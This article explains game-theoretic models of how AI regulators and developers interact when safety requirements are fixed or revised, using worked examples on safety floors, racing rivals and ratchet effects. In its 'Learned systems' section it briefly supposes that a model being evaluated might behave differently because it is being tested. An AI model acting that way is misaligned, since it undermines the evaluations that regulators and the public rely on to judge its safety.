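# Game-theoretic models of regulators and AI developers when safety requirements change

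## The players, their choices and what counts as a solution

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists use it to study regulation because companies adjust to rules, and regulators may then adjust to the companies. The same interaction occurs in the regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A regulator, usually a public agency, sets a safety requirement, and a developer, the company that builds the model, decides how to respond. The regulator may later tighten, relax or drop the requirement, and a developer that expects this has reason to behave differently from one that takes the rule as permanent.

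Models of regulators and AI developers differ mainly in how they treat the regulator. It may announce a rule and keep to it, or revise the rule after the developer has moved. It may also learn about the danger during the game, and its aims may change. The vocabulary is much the same in all these models.

### An invented case

One regulator oversees one developer. The regulator announces that the developer may not sell its new AI model until the model passes a full safety test. Researchers call this kind of test an evaluation. It measures what a model can do or how it behaves, and the regulator uses it to decide whether the developer has met a requirement. The developer then chooses High or Low spending on safety. After that, the regulator either keeps the full test or relaxes it to a light check that any model passes. A model with Low safety spending fails the full test and is never sold.

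Rasmusen (2005), in *The Rules of the Game*, describes a game by its players, actions, payoffs and information, then sets these out in an order of play. Players are people or organisations that consider each other's choices when making their own. The regulator and the developer are players, but customers are not, because here they buy whatever is on sale and do not try to change anyone's conduct. The developer chooses between High and Low, and the regulator between Keep and Relax. We assume that the regulator can see what the developer spent before it reconsiders, and that neither knows whether the AI model will one day cause a serious accident. Game theorists represent chance as Nature, a pseudo-player that moves at random with stated probabilities.

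A payoff covers everything a player cares about, selfish or not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* stresses, so the modeller has to decide what each player cares about. Here the developer cares about profit. It earns 12 if the model goes on sale, pays 5 for High safety spending or 2 for Low, and pays 1 more to go through the full test. The regulator cares about the public. A model on sale is worth 10 to the public, an accident would do 20 in harm, and running the full test costs 1. The chance of an accident is 5% after High spending and a full test (which catches some leftover faults), 15% after High spending and a light check, and 35% after Low spending and a light check. Multiplying these chances by the harm of 20 gives expected harms of 1, 3 and 7.

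| | Regulator keeps the full test | Regulator relaxes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer spends High | 6, 8 | 7, 7 |
| Developer spends Low | −3, −1 | 10, 3 |

In each cell the developer's payoff comes first. At the bottom right, for example, the developer gets 12 − 2 = 10 and the public gets 10 − 7 = 3. At the bottom left the model fails, so the developer loses its 3 and the regulator pays for a test but gains nothing from it.

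Suppose the developer treated the regulator's choice as a matter of chance, with a 50% probability each for Keep and Relax. High would then bring 6.5 on average and Low only 3.5, so the developer would spend High. This is a decision problem, with a single decision-maker and a set of odds. But the regulator chooses according to its own payoffs. If the developer has already spent Low, the regulator gets −1 from Keep and 3 from Relax, so it relaxes the test. A developer that works this out expects 10 from Low, so it spends Low. Rasmusen gets the same reversal with a dry cleaner deciding whether to open in a town that already has one. The predicted decision changes when the rival's own best choice replaces a guess about its prices.

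A related case is the planning problem, in which a government optimises and everyone else reacts according to a fixed rule. Such a model can be useful, but it isn't really a game, because the developer never anticipates what the regulator will do.

### Equilibrium, and why the order of moves matters

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. The developer's best response is High against the full test (6 versus −3) and Low against the light check (10 versus 7). The regulator's best response is to keep the test if the developer chooses High (8 versus 7) and to relax it if the developer chooses Low (3 versus −1).

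A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The table has two equilibria in which neither player randomises: High spending with the full test, and Low spending with the light check. In a third, both players randomise. The regulator much prefers the first and the developer the second, but the definition does not determine which will occur.

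The outcome depends on the order of moves, even when the eight payoffs in the table stay the same. Suppose first that the developer moves first and the regulator sees how much it spends. Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last choice and working back. The regulator would keep the test after High, leaving the developer 6, and relax it after Low, leaving the developer 10. The developer therefore spends Low and gets 10, while the regulator gets 3. Now suppose the regulator moves first and cannot revise its choice. If it keeps the full test, the developer spends High and the regulator gets 8. If it relaxes the test, the developer spends Low and the regulator gets 3. The regulator therefore keeps the test and gets 8, while the developer gets 6.

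Moving "first" here depends more on what the players know than on the calendar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns, one of which chooses its plan months before the other. If neither learns the other's plan before choosing, they are in effect moving simultaneously. Likewise, if the regulator could not see safety spending, its decision in June about money spent in January would belong to the simultaneous game, and both equilibria would again be possible.

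Game theorists call a game with a fixed first mover a leader-follower game, or a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader chooses in the knowledge that the follower will see the choice and play a best response to it. If the regulator leads with a requirement *r*, for instance a floor (a minimum level of safety), and the developer follows with a level of safety *s*, the regulator solves

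maximise U_R(*r*, *s*\*(*r*)) over *r*, where *s*\*(*r*) is the *s* that maximises U_D(*r*, *s*).

U_R and U_D are the two players' payoffs. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022) model AI regulation this way and allow either side to lead. They recommend that companies lead in civilian uses, and that regulators lead in military and safety-critical uses and for AI systems above some capability threshold. But labelling a regulator the leader in a model does not make it one. In the invented case, the regulator makes the first announcement but does not lead, because it can still change its decision.

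A strategy is a full plan that covers every situation a player might face, including those it never expects to reach. Suppose the regulator plans to keep the full test whatever the developer spends. A developer that believes this spends High, the regulator then has no reason to deviate, and the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But the regulator is bluffing, because if the developer spent Low, keeping the test would give the regulator −1 and relaxing it would give 3. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such bluffs by requiring every player's choice to be a best response at every point the game could reach. The only outcome that meets this requirement is Low spending with a relaxed test.

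Commitment is the ability to announce a rule and keep it even when breaking it would later look better. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, recommends modelling commitment as a separate, earlier move, so that the regulator's move "keep the test" becomes "commit to keep the test" before the developer spends anything. The modeller then has to state explicitly which promises a player can bind itself to.

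### Games that go on

Regulators and developers meet more than once. If the case repeats every year with a new model, a player's strategy could depend on the whole record of past tests and broken promises, and there can be very many equilibria. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, study strategies that depend only on the current state, meaning the facts about the past that still affect what players can do or gain from now on. In the simplest version, player *i* receives π_i(*a*_t, θ_t) in year *t*, where *a*_t lists all players' actions that year and θ_t is the state. This year's actions and state determine next year's state, possibly with some randomness. Each player chooses its action based on θ_t alone to maximize the discounted sum of its yearly payoffs. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every player's strategy depends only on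 the current state.

In the invented case, the state might consist of the newest model's abilities and the current estimate of how bad an accident would be. "Keep the full test whenever that estimate is above a certain level" is then an allowable strategy. The regulator could not, however, be strict this year because the developer cut corners on some long-withdrawn model, since that history no longer affects anyone's payoff. The choice of state variables therefore determines which behavior the model can represent. If reputation is left out, for example, the model cannot represent a developer that behaves well to earn trust. Maskin and Tirole note that researchers had normally chosen the variables case by case, and they propose a general method for deriving them from the game itself.

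An evolutionary game drops the assumption that anyone calculates an optimum. Picture many developers and many regulators, one per country perhaps, meeting in random pairs. Each follows a habit, and habits that pay better spread, through imitation or because their holders last longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the usual equation, known as the replicator dynamics:

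d*p*/d*t* = *p*(*W* − *W̄*)/*W̄*

Here *p* is the share of a population that follows a strategy, *W* is that strategy's average payoff, and *W̄* is the average payoff across the whole population. (Adding the same constant to every payoff keeps *W̄* positive.) If a share *y* of regulators keep the full test, a High-spending developer earns 7 − *y* and a Low-spending one earns 10 − 13*y*, so High spreads when more than a quarter of regulators keep the test. Similarly, keeping the test spreads among regulators only when more than four fifths of developers spend High. A solution is now a mix of strategies to which the population returns after a small disturbance. Both non-random equilibria in the table qualify, and which one the population settles at depends on where it started.

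### Three reasons why a requirement changes

A requirement may change on a fixed schedule. For example, the regulator might announce at the outset that the light check applies this year and the full test applies from next January, whatever the developer does. Game theorists call a plan like this an open-loop strategy. Once the schedule is published, the developer faces an ordinary decision problem. It spends Low and earns 10 if the model will be ready this year, or spends High and earns 6 if it won't, so it may well hurry to finish before January.

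A requirement may also change in response to what the developer did. In the invented case, Low spending leads to the relaxed test, and the developer knows this. Its spending therefore affects both the model's safety and the rule. Conversely, a good test result may lead the regulator to ask for more next time.

The change may also follow new evidence of danger, which a modeller represents as a move by Nature. Suppose that after the developer has spent its money, researchers find that an accident would cost the public 40 and not 20. Relaxing the test after Low spending is now worth 10 − 0.35 × 40 = −4 to the regulator, which is worse than the −1 it gets from keeping the test. It therefore keeps the test, and the developer gets −3. If *q* is the probability of such news, Low spending brings the developer an expected 10(1 − *q*) − 3*q*, or 10 − 13*q*. High spending brings 6 with or without the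 news, since the regulator keeps the test in both cases. The developer therefore does better with High spending once *q* exceeds 4/13, roughly 31%, even if the regulator has made no promise to keep the test.

These causes can be hard for outsiders to tell apart. Evidence of danger may come from the developer's own tests, and a developer that chooses which tests to run can influence what evidence turns up. Knowing only that a regulator relaxed a test is not enough to decide which kind of model to use.

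### Fixed and endogenous motives

Through all of these changes, the regulator's actions and its beliefs about the danger changed, but it always aimed to maximise public benefit minus expected harm and the cost of testing. An aim is exogenous, or fixed from outside the model, when the modeller sets it at the start and does not change it. A regulator whose fixed aim is the welfare of society is called a public-interest regulator.

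A fixed motive need not be public-spirited. For example, the regulator's payoff could equal the public's payoff plus λ times the developer's profit, where λ (lambda) measures how much the regulator cares about the industry. If λ is 1.5, then after High spending, relaxing the test is worth 7 + 1.5 × 7 = 17.5 to the regulator and keeping it is worth 8 + 1.5 × 6 = 17, so the regulator relaxes the test even for a careful developer. This regulator strongly favours industry, but its motive is still fixed because the modeller chose λ and nothing in the game can change it.

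The regulator's motive becomes endogenous when the model itself explains where λ comes from. Suppose profits pay for lobbying, and λ each year equals 0.15 times the developer's profit the year before. After a year of High spending and full testing, profit was 6 and λ is 0.9, so the regulator still narrowly prefers to keep the test for a developer that spends High (13.4 against 13.3). After a year of Low spending and light checks, profit was 10 and λ is 1.5, so the regulator relaxes the test for everybody. The developer's actions this year therefore affect what the regulator wants next year. The most familiar example is capture, in which an industry's influence turns regulation away from the public interest, but rewards inside the agency could play the same role.

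A model has to state its rule for λ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a proposed solution that tacitly changes the payoffs is a solution to a different game. The warning applies here because a modeller who can adjust the regulator's aims at will can "explain" any change in requirements.

### Learned systems

Both players so far have been organisations run by people. The invented case could also involve learned systems, which are AI systems whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs score well. The developer might let a learned system decide how much to spend on safety. The model being tested is also a learned system, and it might behave differently because it is being tested.

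A player in game theory need not have a human mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists want the theory to apply to a bee or a country as readily as to a person. The player must, more often than not, choose as if it were maximising some payoff. Subgame perfection also assumes that players know everything strategically relevant and use all of it. The table gives the developer's payoffs (6, 7, −3 and 10), whereas a learned system comes with no such table. Its designers know what they rewarded in training, but they have to observe the finished system to find out what it pursues in a new situation and how consistently. Until they do, its "best response" is a guess about how it will act.

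## A regulator that sets the requirement first and keeps it

Companies are easier to predict than learned systems, especially when they know the rule in advance and expect it to last. The simplest models of AI regulation assume both conditions. The regulator announces a minimum safety requirement, the developer responds, and the requirement does not change.

The assumption that a regulator sets its requirement first and keeps it fits some rules. Legislatures are slow to pass laws and usually slow to amend them, so a developer planning its next model can treat the law as given. For safety-critical uses, Zhang and colleagues argue that the rule should exist before the product does, because a company collects the short-term profit from a risky product but bears only part of the long-term damage, some of which is irreversible. They also cite an earlier result that the player who moves first does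 at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided that the second player breaks ties in the first player's favor.

Perhaps the best reason to assume that the regulator keeps its requirement is that this isolates the requirement's effect. If a requirement lowers safety in a model where everyone obeys it and the regulator never revises it, the fault must lie in the requirement itself.

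In the leader-follower model of Zhang and colleagues, the company chooses a whole strategy, from research to deployment, which determines the AI's scores on six qualities (performance, robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and security). But they compute no equilibrium and leave both players' payoff functions open, and without definite payoffs nobody can work out whether a particular minimum requirement would make AI safer.

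### Two companies and two floors

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), published in *PNAS* in 2026, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari ask which company in a supply chain a minimum safety requirement should bind. A general developer, G, builds an AI model, and a specialist, D, adapts it for one use. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a company that builds an application for clinical notes on top of another company's model.

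Safety is a single number that starts at zero. The regulator first announces two floors, θ_G for the developer and θ_D for the specialist, either of which may be zero. G then raises safety to β0, which must be at least θ_G. D raises it further to β1, which must be at least θ_D. Finally the product goes on sale and brings in revenue of rβ1, of which G receives a share δ and D the rest. The payoffs are

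U_G = δrβ1 − c0β0²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)²

Each company pays only for the safety it adds. The squares mean that doubling an investment quadruples its cost, and c0 and c1 set how expensive safety is for each company. If either company abstains, there is no product and both get zero.

In this example, c0, c1 and r are all 1 and the companies split revenue equally, so δ is 1/2. Backward induction starts with D. One more unit of safety brings D 0.5 in revenue and costs it 2(β1 − β0) at the margin, so D adds 0.25 to whatever level G chose, giving β1 = β0 + 0.25. G knows this and maximises 0.5(β0 + 0.25) − β0², which gives β0 = 0.25 and final safety of 0.5. Each company takes in 0.25, spends 0.25² = 0.0625 and earns 0.1875.

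Now suppose the regulator requires D, and only D, to deliver safety of at least 0.4, which is below the 0.5 the product already reaches. If G invests nothing, D has to supply the whole 0.4 itself, at a cost of 0.16 against revenue of 0.2. That leaves D with 0.04, which is still better than walking away. G receives 0.2 and spends nothing, so it does better than the 0.1875 it earned before. Investing any β0 up to 0.15 would be a waste for G, because D would still stop at 0.4. Above 0.15 the requirement no longer affects D, and the best G can do is the old 0.1875. So G invests nothing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

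Without the floor, the same strategy would fail, because D would add only its usual 0.25 and G would earn 0.125. The floor guarantees G that D will do the safety work.

Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. In the example, every floor on D between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this way. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, because the guaranteed revenue is too small to change G's behavior. A floor above 0.5 raises safety, since the product has to meet it.

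A strict floor on D alone can instead leave D with no profit. At θ_D = 1, D cannot afford to do all the work, so G must contribute at least 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29, to keep D in business. G contributes only that much, so safety reaches 1, but D's costs use up all its revenue while G earns about 0.41. (D is then indifferent between complying and leaving, and the model assumes that it complies.) Laufer and colleagues note that rules aimed only at specialists often let the developer contribute just enough to keep them in business.

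A floor of 0.5 on G alone reverses the positions. G has to invest 0.5, D adds its usual 0.25, and safety reaches 0.75. D now earns 0.3125 and G earns 0.125. G abandons the product if its floor exceeds about 0.68, which caps final safety at roughly 0.93.

Finally, the regulator sets θ_G = 0.5 and θ_D = 1. After G has invested 0.5, D would prefer to stop at 0.75 but has to go on to 1. G has no reason to exceed its floor, since extra investment would only save D money. Each company takes in 0.5 and spends 0.25. Safety is twice its unregulated level, and both companies' profits are a third higher.

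| Floors | G's investment (β0) | Final safety (β1) | G earns | D earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 on D | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 on D | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 on G | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 on G, 1 on D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### Regulation as a commitment device

It seems odd that a rule could make both companies richer, because a floor only takes options away, and the companies could agree to invest 0.5 each without one if that is profitable.

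Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but collects only half the revenue from it. Suppose they agree to add 0.5 each, and G invests first. D then earns 0.25 if it keeps the agreement and 0.3125 if it adds only 0.25, so it adds 0.25 and leaves G with 0.125. G expects this and doesn't invest 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by breaking the agreement, although both would gain if neither did.

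The two floors prevent either side from letting the other down, so Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device. So far, commitment has meant the regulator binding itself. Here, the regulator's commitment also lets the companies bind each other. Together the companies earn 0.375 without rules and 0.5 with the two floors, so the rules are worth up to 0.125 to them. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some firms publicly call for regulation.

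That conclusion is weaker if a contract might do the same job as the regulator. In the June 2025 version of their paper, Laufer and colleagues point out that the companies are using a very simple contract, a fixed split of revenue, and that the floors in effect add terms to it. If G and D could write "D will bring safety to 1" into a contract that a court would enforce, they would not need the regulator. The case for public rules then depends on safety being hard to specify or verify in private agreements, or on there being too many specialists to negotiate with. The model doesn't cover either possibility.

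The other is that "both gain" compares the two floors with no rules. G does much better when the regulator sets a floor of 1 on D alone (0.41 against 0.25), and safety is just as high. A developer that asks for regulation may well be asking for that version.

### How far the results extend

Laufer and colleagues prove that neither result depends on the numbers in the example. Whenever costs are quadratic and both companies get a share of the revenue, there is a floor on D, below the unregulated safety level, that makes the product less safe.

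The proof uses a floor just under the unregulated level. G can switch to the smallest investment that keeps D in business, which is the larger of zero and θ_D − √((1 − δ)rθ_D/c1). Final safety then drops only slightly, so G loses almost no revenue, but its costs drop by a definite amount. If the floor is close enough to the unregulated level, G saves more than it loses. Laufer and colleagues expect a similar proof to work when costs rise with a power higher than two.

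The range of floors that backfire depends on how the revenue is split. If G gets only 20% of the revenue in the example, floors on D between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire, a much narrower range than with an equal split.

The result on mutual gains is equally general. If the regulator sets G's floor a small amount ε above G's unregulated choice, and D's floor 2ε above the unregulated final safety level, each company has to add ε more than it would have chosen. G's payoff changes by δrε − c0ε² and D's by (1 − δ)rε − c1ε². For small ε the squared terms are negligible, so both changes are positive. In the example, ε = 0.25 gives the floors of 0.5 and 1, and each company gains 0.0625. At ε = 0.5, the floors are 0.75 and 1.5, the gains are zero, and safety is three times its unregulated level.

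In the March 2025 version of the paper, the companies can renegotiate their split once they know the rule. With a floor of 0.49 on D and a bargain that maximises their total profit, G's share rises from 50% to almost 88%. Each company then adds 0.245, and the product ends at 0.49 instead of 0.5, so the floor still backfires, though the harm is small. Simulations with other standard bargaining rules gave the same result.

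Real products also have to perform well, so Laufer and colleagues add performance as a second attribute that companies can invest in and buyers pay for. They solved 49,686 such games on a computer, varying both floors and the revenue split while keeping the costs of safety and performance independent. Floors just below the unregulated safety level backfired when they fell mainly on D. Both companies gained from floors that burdened them about equally, and their joint profit was again highest at 0.5 and 1. In a finer search of 105,651 regulated games, with revenue split equally, they again found floors that backfired and floors that benefited both companies, along with floors so strict that the companies gave up.

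Laufer and colleagues prove that, with two attributes, backfiring occurs in every quadratic-cost game in which the companies would invest in both safety and performance if there were no rules. It can occur even if safety work makes performance more expensive, provided this effect is not too strong. A floor on G alone never causes backfiring.

In the two-attribute simulations, when only D faced a floor, G left D to bring safety up to the required level and put all its effort, including what it saved on safety, into performance. If combining safety and performance was costly enough, D then invested only in safety.

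Both results require that buyers already pay for some safety. If buyers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one, and safety work brings no other benefit, G invests nothing in safety, so a weak floor on D cannot make G invest less. But the companies' gains also disappear, because floors would add costs without bringing in revenue. The model takes as given how much buyers of AI products pay for safety, which is an empirical question.

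The model also assumes that D can only add safety. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting an AI model to improve its performance can make it less safe, especially when the developer has published the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour). A floor on G would then protect the public less than the example suggests, because D could remove safety that G had added.

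### What rivals can sustain without a regulator

G and D are partners, and their game ends after D moves. Two rival developers, however, can watch each other and retaliate. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether such rivals could restrain themselves without a regulator. They wrote the paper in September 2026, the same month that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower frontier development so that safety research could catch up.

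Each of the two firms in the model chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing alignment research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* that is less than 1. There is no danger as long as the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β. "Pacing" means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*.

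In the simplest case, the disaster rate λ is the same everywhere above the threshold. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), but they face the risk λ. If λ is smaller than this gain in growth, both firms prefer racing, and no threat can keep them pacing permanently. If they also discount the future heavily enough, perpetual racing is the only subgame-perfect outcome when they start level at the threshold.

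The second cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, the extra growth that a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If λ is above this cutoff, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium and pacing is.

Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer the pacing equilibrium, but neither can reach it by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, in which the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the risk, which rises with distance above the threshold, is equivalent to a constant rate of 0.9. If the rival races throughout, a leader earns 0.3448 per unit of initial profit by racing from the start, and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up and then racing again. To sustain pacing, each firm must expect the other to respond in a way that makes pacing worthwhile.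 For example, both firms can plan to pace until either departs from pacing, and then race forever.

The strength of the threat depends on how soon firms can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm builds a capability and when its rival can see it. With the same α, β and *g*, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate of 0.75, their formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about 0.27, where 1 is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. With any longer delay, a firm can secretly build a large enough lead to make cheating worthwhile. Above the upper cutoff, the delay doesn't matter. They conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through outside evaluators working inside the companies.

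Developers need a regulator to commit for them only in some cases. In the supply chain, good behaviour by both companies is an equilibrium only with the floors in place. In the race at intermediate risk, pacing is already an equilibrium, and a regulator might only have to help the firms settle on it or make their progress visible. At low risk, a rule that forced both firms to pace would lower both their profits, so it would be an ordinary restriction that they would oppose.

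However, "low risk" here means low relative to the firms' own profits, because a disaster in this model costs them only their future income. If a disaster would also kill people or wreck other industries, the public would want pacing at levels of λ where the firms still prefer to race. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took such losses into account. The model therefore gives reason to expect self-restraint from firms that have a lot to lose, but the public has little reason to rely on that restraint when the firms would bear only a small part of the total loss.

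### A regulator with no aims of its own

Fudenberg and Koh leave out the regulator. Laufer and colleagues include one that announces two floors but has no payoff, so their model doesn't determine which floors it would choose. In the worked example, a regulator that wanted the highest joint profit would set floors of 0.5 and 1. One that cared only about safety would set them at 1 and 2, where safety is 2 and both companies earn zero. One that cared about the specialist might regulate only G. The model describes how companies respond to a rule, which is only half of the leader-follower problem that Zhang and colleagues set out.

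Enforcement is also perfect, because a company cannot choose a safety level below its floor. With the floors at 0.5 and 1, D would gain 0.0625 by ignoring its floor, so an expected fine above that amount would deter it. If D is sure to comply, G could gain more, an extra 0.16, by cutting its investment to about 0.29. The regulator would therefore need a much larger expected fine for G than for D, and it would have to be able to measure the safety of a model that has not yet reached any customer.

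The floors also stay fixed. G invests 0.5 because it trusts that D's floor will still be 1 when D's turn comes. If the regulator dropped D's floor after G invested, D would stop at 0.75 and G would earn 0.125, less than it would have earned with no rules.

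## A regulator that revises the requirement after the developer has moved

Few regulators can credibly promise G that D's floor will not change. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1985) assume that a regulator will change its terms, and the simplest reason they give is that today's administration cannot bind the next one. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, add that long-term plans are expensive to write and that a regulator may want to use information it learns later.

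The developer's own research influences the revision, because what a regulator can reasonably demand depends on what companies have learned to do cheaply.

### A lone developer

Let *x* be the strictness of a safety requirement. It brings the public a benefit of *x* and costs the developer *kx*²/2, where *k* measures how expensive compliance is. For illustration, suppose *k* starts at 2 and research costing *F* would lower it to 1. The regulator counts the developer's costs as well as the public's benefit, so once it knows *k*, it maximises *x* − *kx*²/2, which gives *x* = 1/*k*.

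Without research, the requirement is 0.5 and meeting it costs the developer 2 × 0.5²/2 = 0.25. With research, each level of safety costs less, but the regulator raises the requirement to 1, and meeting it costs 0.5. The developer's compliance cost doubles and it also pays *F*, so it does no research, however small *F* is. Research would raise the net benefit to society from 0.25 to 0.5 − *F*, so it is worth doing for society whenever *F* is below 0.25.

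Announcing *x* = 1 in advance would be a bluff, because without research it would cost 1 to produce a benefit of 1, and the regulator would relax the requirement to 0.5. But if *x* = 1 is binding, the developer pays 1 without research and 0.5 + *F* with it, so it does the research if *F* is below 0.5. (When *F* is between 0.25 and 0.5, the research costs society more than it is worth, and a regulator that could bind itself would choose 0.5.)

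This is the ratchet effect, the incentive to hold back improvement because good performance brings a stricter requirement.

### Hiding ability from the regulator

In the illustration, the regulator can see *k*. In the older ratchet models, only the company knows how efficient it is, and the regulator has to infer this from results.

Freixas and colleagues modeled a central planner who pays a firm for its output in two successive periods without knowing whether the firm's productivity is high or low. If the firm produces a lot in the first period, the planner concludes that its productivity is high and designs a second payment scheme that leaves it no surplus. An efficient firm may therefore produce only as much as an inefficient one would. The planner can get an efficient firm to reveal its productivity by paying a larger first-period bonus per unit of output, but this becomes too expensive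 when the future matters a lot and the two types of firm are similar.

Laffont and Tirole study a regulator that pays a company to carry out a project. The regulator can observe the project's cost, but not how much of it is due to the company's ability and how much to its effort. Ability can take any value within a range, and they prove that no first-period contract makes every type of company reveal its ability.

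Suppose a company behaves as if it were slightly less able than it is, by an amount *d*. Because it was already maximising its first-period profit, this small departure reduces that profit only by an amount proportional to *d*². In the second period, the regulator underestimates the company and leaves it a profit of about *d*. If *d* is 0.1, the loss is on the order of 0.01 and the gain is about 0.1 before discounting, so a small understatement always increases the company's total profit. In this model, a regulator that could commit itself would offer the same contract in both periods, and the ratchet effect would disappear.

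The remedies differ too, because an auditor might find a cheap method that a company is concealing but can't find one that the company never did the research to develop.

### Car emissions in the 1970s

The 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required cuts of at least 90% from 1970 levels in the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons emitted by cars of the 1975 model year. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) uses the term "technology forcing" for a standard that existing technology cannot meet. The amendments let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for one year if carmakers were unable to meet them (Vinsel, *Establishing the State of the Art*). EPA's *Decision of the Administrator on Remand* (1973) names American Motors, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and International Harvester as applicants for a suspension.

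Carmakers knew that a lack of progress might win them a delay. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) models this situation as a game in which the regulator cannot commit to a standard and doesn't fully know what the industry can invent. According to *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006), Yao shows that an industry choosing its investment jointly has reason to invest too little.

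The history fits this prediction only partly. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* reports that standards went unmet and deadlines moved back. But *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, by MECA, a trade association of emission-control manufacturers, describes substantial progress by the mid-1970s. Carmakers met interim standards, while Congress and the EPA delayed the final ones. Puller cites analysts who accuse the carmakers of stalling. An industry that had tried hard and failed would also have asked for a delay, and the EPA had trouble telling which had happened. A 1969 consent decree had forbidden the carmakers to share emissions research with each other, which Vinsel says created an information vacuum.

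The decree also raises a doubt about treating the industry as one decision-maker. Competing companies may have reasons to innovate that a single company or a united industry does not.

### Puller's four stages

In Puller's game, a regulator wants to maximise social welfare and several companies want to maximise profit. Everyone knows everyone's costs and payoffs.

1. The regulator announces a standard that will apply to every company. Meeting it reduces harm to outsiders but makes no difference to customers.
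2. Each company decides how much to invest in making compliance cheaper.
3. The regulator sees the results and sets the final standard, which may be stricter or laxer than the first.
4. The companies compete for customers, with costs that depend on the final standard and on their research.

Puller solves the game by backward induction, so the companies anticipate how the regulator will react to their research instead of relying on its first announcement. To find the commitment outcome, he removes the third stage.

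A company keeps adding research until the last unit brings in as much as it costs. Puller divides this condition into five effects:

saving on own compliance + profit from rivals' higher costs = own cost of the stricter standard + profit lost to rivals who copy + cost of the research

The second term on the left is the incentive to raise rivals' costs. When one company's research persuades the regulator to tighten a common standard, its competitors' costs rise and it wins business from them. The first term on the right is the ratchet effect. If the standard cannot change, both terms are zero, and the company weighs only the direct saving against copying and the cost of research. A regulator that revises the standard therefore gets more research than one that commits to it if the incentive to raise rivals' costs is larger than the ratchet effect, and less if it is smaller. A single company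 has no rivals, so only the ratchet effect remains.

The earlier illustration can be extended to two developers facing the same requirement. The regulator now maximises 2*x* minus both developers' costs. If neither does research, *x* is 0.5 and each has a compliance cost of 0.25, as before. If only one does, *x* rises to 2/3, the researcher's compliance cost falls to 0.22, and its rival's rises to 0.44. The ratchet is weaker than with one developer because the regulator also has to consider the developer that did no research.

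Now suppose that research costs 0.05 and that when one developer's costs rise, the other wins customers worth half the increase. The table gives each developer's payoff, counting only compliance costs, research costs and the gains from customers won.

| | B does research | B does none |
|---|---|---|
| A does research | −0.30, −0.30 | −0.05, −0.33 |
| A does none | −0.33, −0.05 | −0.125, −0.125 |

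Each developer does better by doing research, whatever the other does. So both do research and end up with a requirement of 1 and payoffs of −0.30, much worse than if neither had done any. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here the public benefits from it. If the two could decide jointly, they would agree to do no research, as in Yao's model.

This is a reason to be suspicious of joint research, though Puller thinks the danger is limited as long as members can also do research alone. The major carmakers and oil refiners set up a joint project on cleaner gasoline in 1989, and two of the oil companies in it, Unocal and ARCO, also did their own research.

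Puller gives a numerical version in which one or two companies choose how much to produce, and the total quantity determines the price. The standard is the share of pollution harm that each unit of output must avoid. The last column compares the gain in social welfare with the largest gain possible if the regulator also controlled research.

| | Final standard | Research per company | Share of possible gain |
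|---|---|---|---|
| One company, regulator commits | 0.90 | 0.12 | 98% |
| One company, regulator revises | 0.77 | 0 | 83% |
| Two companies, regulator commits | 0.98 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two companies, regulator revises | 0.97 | 0.08 | 99% |

A single company does no research at all when the regulator can revise. With two, the lack of commitment hardly matters.

This depends on the innovator being able to keep its methods private, because sharing them lowers its rivals' costs even as the stricter standard raises them. If 40% of each company's research leaks to the other, research falls by half, to 0.04. At 80%, research stops and the standard drops to 0.90.

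### Companies that want stricter rules

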